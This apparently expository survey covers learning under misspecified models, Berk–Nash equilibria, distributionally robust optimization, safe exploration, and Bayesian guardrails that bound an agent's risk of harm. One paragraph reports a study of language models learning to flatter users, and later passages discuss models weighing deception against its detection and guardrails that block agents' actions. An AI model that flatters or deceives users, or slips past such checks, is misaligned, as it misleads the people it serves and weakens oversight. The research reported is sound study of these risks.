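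After charging $2 for a long time, the monopolist predicts 10 sales at $10. That would bring in $100 instead of $68, so the monopolist raises the price to $10. After charging $10 for a long time and selling only 2 units, the monopolist predicts at least 26 sales at $2 and lowers the price again. The monopolist never stops switching between the two prices, but the share of periods at $10 converges to 1 in 36.

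Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, a paper published in 2016, gave a general definition of the states where such a process can come to rest. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the agent takes action a. Let Q(·|a) be the true distribution of outcomes after that action, and Q_θ(·|a) the distribution according to candidate θ. The closest candidates are

$$\Theta(\sigma)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{a}\sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

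The behavior σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

- Every action that the agent takes is best under that belief.
- The belief puts all its weight on candidates in Θ(σ).

When the robot's true failure rates are 3% and 13%, always going fast and always going slowly are both equilibria. When they are 9% and 28%, the only equilibrium is to go fast 42% of the time. Esponda and Pouzo's main result is that if behavior converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

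### Which actions can last

The converse is false, because learning can't settle at some equilibria. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, give an example with a seller who charges a whole number of dollars from 3 to 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly from $3 to $7, but the seller thinks the range is either $0 to $8 or $2 to $10. At a price of $5, half the customers buy, while the two hypotheses predict 37.5% and 62.5%. They are equally wrong, so the log-odds follow a random walk, as with the two biased models of a fair coin. The price of $5 is best if the high range is right, which makes it a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Eventually, though, a run of low sales convinces the seller that the low range is right, and the seller cuts the price to $4. Three quarters of customers then buy, exactly as the high range predicts, and the seller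 goes back to $5.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove a stricter condition that an action must meet to be the final one. For every closest candidate, the action must be best under some belief limited to candidates that predict the same outcomes for that action as that candidate does. If the action is the single best choice under every belief over the closest candidates, it is also stable, meaning that an agent whose initial beliefs are near enough to those candidates will, with high probability, settle on it permanently. Both of the robot's speeds are stable when the true rates are 3% and 13%. The theorems assume finitely many actions and outcomes, but they hold however much the agent cares about the future. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) narrows the possible limits further for models with a continuum of parameters.

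*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language models that flatter their users. In the paper's model, an agent assumes that flattery wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ. Suppose users approve of flattery 60% of the time and honesty 80%. An agent that flatters sees 60% approval, concludes that honesty would get 40%, and keeps flattering. If both true rates are below 50%, the agent switches back and forth between flattery and honesty. The paper reports that six families of language models behaved in experiments as the theory predicts. These results make the mechanism plausible, but they don't establish that deployed systems flatter people for this reason.

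### When learning makes behavior worse

An agent that starts with the right action can learn to choose a bad one. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies people who are certain of an inflated view of their own ability and learn about something else.

For example, a manager contributes 2 units of output but believes it is 3. The team's quality adds 10, and the ideal amount to delegate equals the team's quality. Each unit of delegation away from that ideal lowers output by half a unit. If the manager had to delegate 10 regardless, output would average 12, and the manager would come to believe that the team's quality was about 9.3. A manager who is free to choose would then delegate less. This lowers output, which makes the manager think even less of the team and delegate less again.

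The process ends when the manager believes that the team's quality is 8. The manager then expects 3 + 8 = 11 units and gets 2 + 10 − 1 = 11, so average output gives no sign of a mistake. If each unit of wrong delegation reduced output by 0.9 instead of 0.5, the manager would end up believing that the team's quality is zero. The manager therefore ends up furthest from the best action when mistakes reduce output the most.

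Underconfidence does much less damage. In the original example, a manager who believes their own contribution is 1 would overestimate the team by only about 0.7, because the losses from delegating too much bring the estimate back down. The overconfident manager's spiral depends on the setting. If ability and team quality affect output only through their sum, the two errors cancel and the manager ends up acting optimally. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the theory with a laboratory study in which letting biased participants experiment was sometimes counterproductive.

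### A correct model can fail too

The manager starts out certain of something false, but an agent can also stay wrong when the truth is among the possibilities it considers. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) study an agent that knows outcomes follow y = α + βx plus normal noise, chooses x, and learns α and β by Bayes' rule.

Suppose x is advertising, y is sales revenue, which averages α + βx, and advertising costs x²/2, so the best choice is x = β. The true α and β are both 10. An advertiser who believes that α is 35 and β is 5 chooses x = 5 and expects revenue of 35 + 25 = 60. True average revenue at x = 5 is also 60 (10 + 50), so the belief fits perfectly at that level of advertising. Average profit is 47.5, but it would be 60 at x = 10.

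Random noise may never correct this belief, because the advertiser can learn about β only from variation in x. The precision of the estimate grows with the sum of squared deviations of x from its average. As beliefs settle, x settles too, and this sum stops growing. Kaji and colleagues prove that for almost every true parameter that meets their conditions, the estimate of β converges to a wrong value with probability one. The main conditions are that x depends smoothly on the agent's beliefs, and that it responds to changes in the believed β that leave predicted revenue unchanged.

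The result covers agents that maximize each period's expected payoff, an objective that Kaji and colleagues consider natural for AI systems that handle a recurring decision. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) studies agents that also value the information their actions will produce. Doob's theorem does not rule out such failures, because it concerns independent observations that can distinguish the candidates. Realizability therefore does not guarantee that an agent learns the truth when its own choices determine what it observes.

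### World models trained on cautious behavior

The formula for Θ(σ) also applies when engineers train a world model on records of someone else's driving, with σ(a) as the share of the driver's actions that were a. An action that the driver never took has a share of zero and drops out of the sum, so a good fit is no direct evidence that the model predicts that action's effects correctly. Those predictions come from the prior and from the way the model links that action to others.

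That connection can be badly wrong. Suppose the robot's true failure rates are 9% at low speed and 28% at high speed, and the records contain 1,000 slow trips with 90 failures. These records favor the flat hypothesis by about 10²⁹ to 1. The model would also do well in a test on new slow trips, since its predicted failure rate of 10% is close to the true 9%. But it estimates that high speed adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate, when it actually adds 19.

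Adding a few fast trips would not correct this, because the flat hypothesis remains closer to the truth until 42% of the trips are fast. Esponda and Pouzo point out more generally that a misspecified agent's beliefs can be wrong, and can depend on its own actions, even if it keeps experimenting. A model with a separate failure rate for each speed would do much better. After 50 fast trips, its estimate of the high-speed failure rate would typically be within about 6 percentage points of the truth, though the robot would fail on about 14 of those trips.

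*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the standard driving datasets contain almost no collisions, partly because the drivers who record them resolve most dangerous situations in time. The paper tested two leading world models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam images from up to two seconds before real accidents. The models often generated videos in which the collision never happened. A self-driving car's planner that relies on such a model may rate a dangerous path as highly as a cautious one.

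The researchers then trained a new model on a mixture of routine driving and real accident videos. It predicted imminent collisions better and rarely generated false ones in routine driving. In 200 difficult scenes where only one of two proposed paths succeeded, it picked the successful path more reliably than Vista did. However, about 40% of the distinct training clips showed crashes, which is far more than on real roads. Even if the model ranks paths well, the frequency of crashes in its generated videos is therefore a poor guide to the actual probability of a crash.

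Other researchers produce the missing data deliberately. *ReSim* (2025) adds dangerous driving from a simulator, and *SAFER* (2026) trains its risk predictor on staged failures. This avoids real crashes, but a simulator is a model too and may be wrong about the same situations.

### Exploration when errors cannot be undone

An agent that is pessimistic about untried actions avoids them, whether or not they are dangerous. Xu and colleagues analyze an agent that chooses between honesty and a deception that people might detect. If every detection rate the agent considers possible is high enough that deception is not worth the risk, the agent always stays honest, so it never gathers evidence about the true rate.

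Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate the loss this can cause with a central bank that must choose between a floating currency and one pegged to the dollar. The bank thinks the chance of a speculative attack on a pegged currency is either 10%, which is the truth, or 90%. If it starts out confident enough in 90%, it lets the currency float forever, because floating reveals nothing about attacks on a peg. Its payoff then averages 0.5 per period, when it could average 1.15. This can happen even if the bank is very patient.

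The obvious remedy is to explore, which means trying actions that look worse in order to learn about them. This works well if mistakes do little harm. Otherwise, collecting the evidence can do more harm than good. To show with 95% confidence that an action causes harm less than once in 1,000 attempts, an agent needs about 3,000 attempts without harm. If the true rate is 1 in 100, the agent has about a 50% chance of causing harm within the first 70 attempts.

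Small risks add up when a single error can be irreparable. An agent that tries one new action a day, each with a 0.1% chance of permanent disaster, has a 31% chance of disaster within a year. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, in sufficiently difficult environments, any agent guaranteed to become optimal eventually will be destroyed or incapacitated by its own exploration. Many guarantees for learning agents avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. The paper compares safe exploration to childhood, when parents keep the surroundings forgiving enough that a child might break an arm but not a neck.

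In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) makes a similar criticism of optimistic exploration, in which an agent treats uncertain actions as if they will turn out well. That approach assumes that later gains can make up for early losses. Plaut instead studies an agent that has no mentor to ask for help and holds back when a situation looks unfamiliar. Its performance guarantees depend on how often it meets very unfamiliar situations. Plaut proves that if every situation is very unfamiliar, there is no safe way to explore, and the agent's average performance cannot be guaranteed to approach the best possible.

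## Robust optimization with learned and Bayesian models (2018 to the present)

An agent that can't safely gather more data has to decide with the data it has. Distributionally robust optimization does this cautiously, by choosing the decision that performs best under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. A version for planning over many steps already existed when researchers began applying the idea to large neural networks and Bayesian posteriors, from about 2018. How well these methods work depends mostly on whether the set matches the errors that occur.

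### Training for the worst group

A neural network can be accurate on average and still do poorly on one group of cases. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset of bird pictures in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network classified 97% of test pictures correctly, but 60% in the group where it did worst.

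Their method, group DRO, requires someone to divide the training data into groups beforehand. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of these groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so training minimizes

$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\big]$$

where P_g is the distribution of group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats these steps:

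1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times the example's loss, then rescale all the weights to add up to one.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that example, in proportion to the group's weight.

This alone often did little, because a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, and there is no worst group left to improve. On a task of recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities, plain training and group DRO both scored 41% on the worst group. The method worked once the researchers kept the network from fitting the data perfectly, by penalizing large network weights or stopping training early. After tuning, the worst-group accuracies were:

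| Task | Plain training | Sampling all groups equally | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Blond or dark hair | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points compared with plain training.

### Real shifts were harder

Group DRO did much worse on changes that nobody had described in advance. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested it in *WILDS* on ten datasets with realistic differences between training and test data. For detecting toxic online comments, it raised accuracy on the worst demographic group from 56% to 70%, but it scored lower than plain training on the other nine datasets. All nine included test data from new sources, such as a hospital that had supplied no training data. Data from a new hospital isn't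 a mixture of data from the old ones, so the ambiguity set didn't contain the test distribution.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. Carefully implemented plain training matched or beat the best published results, probably in part because the network was larger than in most earlier papers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without using the test data. The radius of an ambiguity set has to be chosen under the same restriction.

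These scores come from networks such as ResNet-50, which are tiny by 2026 standards, and they don't show which methods work best for current models. The explanation for the failures still applies, because using a larger network doesn't add the missing hospital to the ambiguity set.

### Why bad labels gain weight

Worst-case training emphasizes examples with a high loss. If the model is good, many of these are mislabeled. In a KL ball, the worst distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(c/λ), where c is the cost and a smaller λ means more caution. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong, and a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99%. Its log loss is 0.01 on a correctly labeled example and 4.6 on a mislabeled one. The mislabeled 1% gets 9% of the weight in the worst distribution when λ = 2, and half when λ = 1.

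If the classifier can't tell which labels are wrong, plain training leads it to assign the correct label a probability of 99%. With λ = 2 the optimal probability falls to 95.5%, and with λ = 1 it falls to 91%. The true probability is 100%, so these lower values move the classifier further from the truth. A more flexible network may memorize the wrong labels instead.

Group DRO is less sensitive to scattered errors because it depends only on each group's average loss, but it is still vulnerable if one group has more errors than the others. Unless the network memorizes the wrong labels, a group with 10% of its labels wrong can't have an average log loss below 0.33, while the limit for a group with 1% wrong is 0.06. If the groups are otherwise equally easy, the algorithm will keep shifting weight toward the noisier one even when there is nothing left to learn from it.

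### Planning over many steps

A Markov decision process describes a planner that acts repeatedly. In state s it chooses an action a, pays a cost c(s, a), and moves to state s′ with some transition probability. If the planner knows these probabilities only roughly, it can use an ambiguity set 𝒫(s, a) for each state and action. Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 that the lowest worst-case total cost V then satisfies

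$$V(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{Q\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}Q(s')\,V(s')\Big\}$$

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later costs. Without the maximum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. To solve it, one can start from any guess for V, compute the right-hand side for every state, and repeat with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With KL balls, the inner maximum is the same search over one number as for a single decision.

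The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst distribution for one state and action places no limit on the worst distribution for any other. Without this assumption, finding the best plan is computationally intractable in general. But real errors often have a common cause, which the assumption doesn't account for.

Suppose a robot crosses a bridge, taking ten steps near the left edge and then ten near the right. A steady wind blows either left or right all day, and each step near the downwind edge carries a 2% chance of falling. The risk of the crossing is 18% whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set lets the wind reverse halfway, which gives a worst-case risk of 33%. This bound is safe, but it may stop the robot from making a crossing that is worth the risk.

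Pessimism also compounds with the number of steps. If the modeled chance of harm is one in a million per step, the risk over a trip of 1,000 steps is 0.1%. A KL ball of radius 0.01 around the distribution of the whole trip raises that risk to 0.8%. Using the same radius at every step raises the risk per step to about 0.16% and the risk over the trip to 79%. Dividing the radius by the number of steps brings the trip's risk back to 0.8%, but this is hard to justify if the model is wrong about each step, because its error per step doesn't shrink as the trip gets longer.

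### Three ways to use a posterior

There are several ways to combine a posterior with an ambiguity set. Three proposals are:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{Expected worst case:} && \min_x\ \mathbb E_\theta\Big[\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\theta)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[c(x,Z)]\Big]\\
&\text{Posterior-based set:} && \min_x\ \max_{\mathbb E_\theta[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\theta)]\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[c(x,Z)]\\
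&\text{Robust posterior-based set:} && \min_x\ \max_{\mathrm{MMD}(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[c(x,Z)]
\end{aligned}$$

Here E_θ averages over the posterior, P_θ is the candidate with parameter θ, MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, and P̂ is a forecast designed to resist outliers.

In *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Shapiro, Zhou and Lin proposed the expected worst case. They put a KL ball around each candidate distribution, find the worst expected cost in each ball, and average the results. In *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024) object that this average is not the worst case over any single set. They instead use one set containing every distribution whose average KL divergence from the candidates is at most ε. They also study a KL ball around the posterior predictive distribution.

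These choices can give very different estimates of harm. Suppose the posterior gives 90% probability to a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and 10% to a rate of 1 in 10, so the posterior predictive rate is 1.1%. With a radius of 0.01, the worst rates in the two balls are 0.8% and 14.5%, and the expected worst case is 2.2%. If the high-risk candidate is exactly right, the expected worst case is less than a quarter of the true rate of 10%, even though the truth is at the center of one of the balls.

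The set based on average divergence is even less cautious here. For exponential families, Dellaporta and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{\bar\theta})+G$$

where θ̄ is the posterior average of the model's natural parameters and G measures how much the candidates disagree. The set is therefore an ordinary KL ball around a single candidate, with radius ε − G. For harm rates the natural parameter is the log-odds, and averaging the log-odds puts the center at 0.16%. With ε = 0.01, the worst rate is 0.24%, which is lower than the posterior predictive with no protection at all. The set would need a radius of 0.33 to include the true rate of 10%, while a ball around the posterior predictive would need only 0.14.

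The ball around the posterior predictive therefore seems better for rare harms. But the posterior predictive can have heavy tails, and the worst expected cost can then be infinite, for instance when the model is normal with an unknown variance.

### What learning can remove

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, separate doubt about the posterior from doubt about the likelihood. They allow the posterior to be wrong by a KL divergence of up to ε and each candidate by up to δ. When both are small, the worst expected cost is approximately

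$$\mathbb E[c]+\sqrt{2\delta}\;\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mathrm{sd}(c\mid\theta)\big]+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{sd}_\theta\big(\mathbb E[c\mid\theta]\big)$$

where sd is the standard deviation. The last term disappears as the posterior concentrates, but the middle term usually doesn't. If the harm rate is about 1% and both radii are 0.01, doubt about the posterior adds 0.14 percentage points after 100 trips and 0.014 after 10,000. Doubt about the likelihood adds 1.4 points however many trips there are.

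The approximation is poor for very rare harms. At a nominal rate of one in a million and δ = 0.01, it gives a worst rate of about 0.00014, which is one-eleventh of the correct value.

### The cost of a radius large enough to hold the truth

Shapiro and colleagues tested the expected worst case on a newsvendor whose model assumed exponential demand, when real demand followed a normal distribution cut off at zero. The results with 20 observations were:

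| Method | Average order | Average cost | Variance of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior averaging, no ambiguity set | 16.2 | 32.2 | 833 |
| Radius of about 0.03 | 18.3 | 33.2 | 601 |
| Radius of about 0.34 | 24.4 | 38.6 | 479 |
| Best order if demand were known | 17.4 | 31.0 | 641 |

The radius of 0.34 was an estimate of the KL divergence from the real demand to the model, meant to make the ball just large enough to contain the real demand distribution. It led the newsvendor to order far too much. The smaller radius only had to make the ball large enough to include some distribution under which the order that looked best on the raw data was optimal. It made costs steadier but slightly raised their average. A Wasserstein ball around the raw data did better than either of these balls when the model was wrong, but worse when the model was right.

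The posterior-based sets from 2024 improved on the expected worst case mainly in computing time. In a newsvendor problem with a misspecified model, the version based on average divergence balanced average cost and variance better when only 25 or 100 simulated demands were used. With 900, all the methods performed similarly. On 28 stocks from the Dow Jones index, the average-divergence version did about as well as the expected worst case and ran hundreds of times faster.

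### Moving the center

Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, try to improve the center of the ambiguity set so that a smaller radius is enough. They repeatedly give the observations random weights and find the parameter whose distribution is closest in MMD to the reweighted data. The average of these fitted distributions is P̂, and the ambiguity set is an MMD ball around it.

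Their example fits a normal distribution to data in which 20% of the observations are outliers. They compare how far two distributions are from the center of each set. One is the true distribution without the outliers, and the other is a "pathological" distribution whose mean is too high:

| Ambiguity set | Distance to the pathological distribution | Distance to the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
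| Average KL divergence from the candidates | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| KL ball around the posterior predictive | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| MMD ball around the robust forecast | 0.65 | 0.55 |

As the radius grows, both KL-based sets include the pathological distribution long before the true one. The robust set includes the true distribution first, though only slightly. KL and MMD have different scales, so only the order within each row matters.

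Centering the KL ball closer to the valid distribution permits a much smaller radius, so the decision can be less cautious without losing the guarantee. Suppose valid readings have mean 0 and variance 1, and 20% of the data are errors centered on 5. Fitting a normal model with variance 1 gives a mean of 1, and a KL ball around that model needs a radius of 0.5 to contain the valid distribution. The ball then also contains a normal distribution with mean 2, so a planner whose costs rise with the reading must prepare for an average of 2. If a robust method puts the center at 0.1, a radius of 0.005 is enough, and the worst average is 0.2.

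The experiments mostly support this. In newsvendor problems with 10% or 20% contamination, the robust set gave the best balance of average cost and variance. In a simulated portfolio of five assets, contamination hurt the other methods but not the robust set. Without contamination, however, the KL-based sets from 2024 did better on the newsvendor problem. When demand had two peaks and the model allowed only one, the robust set beat the other Bayesian methods, but a simple MMD ball around the raw data had a lower average cost in most cases. In 2025, as in the older benchmarks, the best method depended on the kind of error.

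Dellaporta and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the distance from P̂ to the data-generating distribution is at most the best candidate's distance plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. The radius therefore has a minimum that more data can't reduce, as with a KL ball around a wrong model.

The test data in the contamination tests contain no outliers, which amounts to assuming that the outliers are mistakes. If the outliers are real, the smaller radius is no longer safe.

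MMD balls can also make decisions far too cautious when serious harm is rare. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between two distributions is never more than 1.41, so moving 39% of the probability to any outcome changes the MMD by at most 0.55. A ball large enough to contain the true distribution in the outlier example therefore includes distributions that give any particular disaster a probability of at least 39%. This may matter little when the worst outcome is unsold stock, but it would keep a robot that had to plan for such a risk from setting out.

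## Bounding harm with a cautious but plausible hypothesis (2020 to 2025)

In robust optimization, someone has to choose the radius of the ambiguity set. Another way to build such a set is to keep every hypothesis that the data leave reasonably plausible, and to judge each action by the one that predicts the most harm. Between 2020 and 2025, several papers proved that agents and safety checks built this way are unlikely to underestimate danger. The proofs assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among the candidates and has some prior weight.

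### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows.

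They argue that tests alone cannot give this kind of assurance. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. A self-driving car may complete a million test miles safely and then become less safe because people start driving more aggressively around it. That is a good argument against relying on tests, but a guarantee relative to a world model has a similar weakness, because the proof doesn't cover aggressive drivers if the model leaves them out.

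By late 2026, the two main programs in this area had diverged. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally wanted to show that powerful AI could do useful work behind a verified "gatekeeper," and to build agreement that it should be deployed only that way. ARIA (2025) cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected ordinary AI progress to provide many of the same capabilities. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program, which runs until the end of 2027, moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modeling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists Dalrymple as an advisor and gives a total budget of £59 million, including £22 million for eight projects on proving software and hardware secure. This work leaves open the harder problem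 of predicting whether an action will hurt someone, which usually needs a much more complex world model than proving that code meets its specification.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, still works on that problem. It has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Its planned "Scientist AI" would predict events without pursuing goals and could block other systems' harmful actions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team that Bengio led, argues that training such a predictor is very unlikely to give it hidden goals. The argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources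 from Nvidia to train and evaluate the system's core components, so the design is still at the research stage.

### An agent that assumes the worst

The idea of considering only plausible hypotheses predates these programs. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealized agent that learns by Bayes' rule and can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human. The agent ranks its hypotheses about the environment by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until they hold more than a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those hypotheses. It hands the decision to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, or if a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do noticeably better.

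Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking goes to zero. Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as some new kind of catastrophe. Let μ_E be a hypothesis that matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If its prior weight is w(μ_E), then

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

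Until E happens, μ_E and the truth predict the same data, so their posterior odds don't change. The truth is unlikely to lose most of its weight, so μ_E is unlikely to either, and with β close enough to 1, μ_E stays in the set. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. The designers never have to describe E. The proof uses realizability because μ_E is a copy of the true environment with one change, and its posterior odds are measured against the truth.

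This protection requires the agent to consider even very unlikely hypotheses. If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires the agent to ignore no more than one twenty-millionth of its total belief. By the same theorem, the agent is discouraged from causing new events that would be good. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while would help, because the true hypothesis would gain weight before the agent took over.

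### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to copying a human demonstrator, in a paper whose final version appeared in 2022. They also changed how the set is built. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight, so that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on. For a plausibility cutoff α, the set is

$$I^{\alpha}=\Big\{\,n:\ w_n\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}w_m\Big\}$$

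Suppose four hypotheses have weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. With α = 0.1, the third needs a weight of at least 9.9%, so the set contains only the first two. With α = 0.05, the set also includes the third but not the fourth.

The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. If one model gives turning left a 70% probability and turning right 30%, and another gives each 50%, the imitator turns left with probability 50%, turns right with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator with probability 20%.

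If the true model of the demonstrator has prior weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. When it does, the imitator's behavior converges to the demonstrator's, and the imitator asks for help less and less often. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge also remains unlikely with the imitator in charge.

In a simulation, the imitator replaced a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It considered 531,441 models of the agent, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever quit. The theorem guarantees far less. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but each run had 32,768 steps, so the sum could not exceed 32,768 anyway. The theorem therefore shows that requests eventually become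 rare but gives no useful estimate of when.

Cohen and colleagues say that a main weakness is the need for a true model, an assumption they call infeasible in many realistic settings. They also give no general advice on choosing α, because the right value depends on the true model's prior weight, which is unknown.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show why agents like these need a mentor. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that knows nothing else cannot tell which is which and cannot safely try one to find out. They call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

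Their agent measures how similar the current situation is to earlier ones, rather than keeping a posterior over possible worlds. It follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Under standard assumptions, its average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. This holds even if some errors are permanent and no situation ever recurs exactly.

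Plaut and colleagues object that earlier results with mentors, including Cohen and Hutter's, compare the agent and the mentor from whatever situation the agent has reached. By that standard, an agent already in Hell performs perfectly, since nothing it does matters anymore. Plaut and colleagues start both from the same place, which is a fairer measure of performance, though Cohen and Hutter have a separate safety theorem to guard against such disasters.

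The new result requires that knowledge about one situation also apply to situations that are close under the measure of similarity. This fails if a patch of ice is almost the same as a wet road under that measure. Learning can also be very slow. Halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps when one number describes a situation, and about 4 million times as many when ten numbers do.

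### A committee whose correct member is outvoted

Bengio and colleagues used the plausible set to build a guardrail, a check that blocks an agent's proposed action if the estimated risk is too high. They introduced the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates, the others can outweigh the correct member.

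Suppose there are ten hypotheses, and the correct one puts the chance of harm at 50% while the others put it at zero. The average is 5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 10% would allow the action. The highest estimate is 50%, which would block it, and the highest estimate can never be below the correct hypothesis's estimate. But in practice hypotheses are not equally plausible, and with enough of them, one will predict disaster from almost any action. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for which hypotheses to include.

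### The bound for independent data

Let h_τ be the probability of harm from the proposed action according to theory τ, and let D be the data. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues consult the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm:

$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau P(\tau\mid D)\,h_\tau$$

They prove that, with enough data, the true probability of harm is at most h_τ̃. The proof needs a list of distinct theories, finite or countably infinite, in which the true theory τ* has positive prior weight. Doob's theorem then implies that τ* eventually has more posterior weight than any other theory. From that point on,

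$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}\ \ge\ P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}\ \ge\ P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h_{\tau^*}$$

The first step holds because τ* has the most weight, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives the result.

The bound can fail when there is too little data, and the theorem does not specify how much is enough. Suppose the true theory has 10% of the weight and predicts harm with probability 50%, while a rival has 90% of the weight and predicts harm with probability 10%. Multiplying weight by harm probability gives 0.05 for the true theory and 0.09 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's estimate and understates the risk fivefold.

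### The bound for dependent data, with its proof

For observations that depend on the agent's earlier actions, Bengio and colleagues use the set I^α from the work on imitation. They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$h_{\tau^*}\ \le\ \max_{\tau\in I^{\alpha}}h_\tau$$

at every time and for every action, including the one that looks safest to a planner.

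The proof follows the true theory's posterior weight w_t, which starts at its prior weight w₀. Let W_t = 1/w_t, let w_t(j) be the weight of theory j, and let p_j(z) be the probability that theory j gives to the next observation z. After z arrives, Bayes' rule gives

$$W_{t+1}=\frac{\sum_j w_t(j)\,p_j(z)}{w_t\,p_{\tau^*}(z)}$$

The observation comes from the true theory, so the expected value of W_{t+1} weights each possible z by p_τ*(z). This cancels the same term in the denominator:

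$$\mathbb E[W_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t}]=\frac{1}{w_t}\sum_j w_t(j)\sum_{z:\,p_{\tau^*}(z)>0}p_j(z)\ \le\ \frac{1}{w_t}=W_t$$

The inequality holds because each theory's probabilities add up to at most one over these outcomes, and the weights add up to one. If observations are continuous, an integral replaces the inner sum. W_t is therefore a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value is never above its current value.

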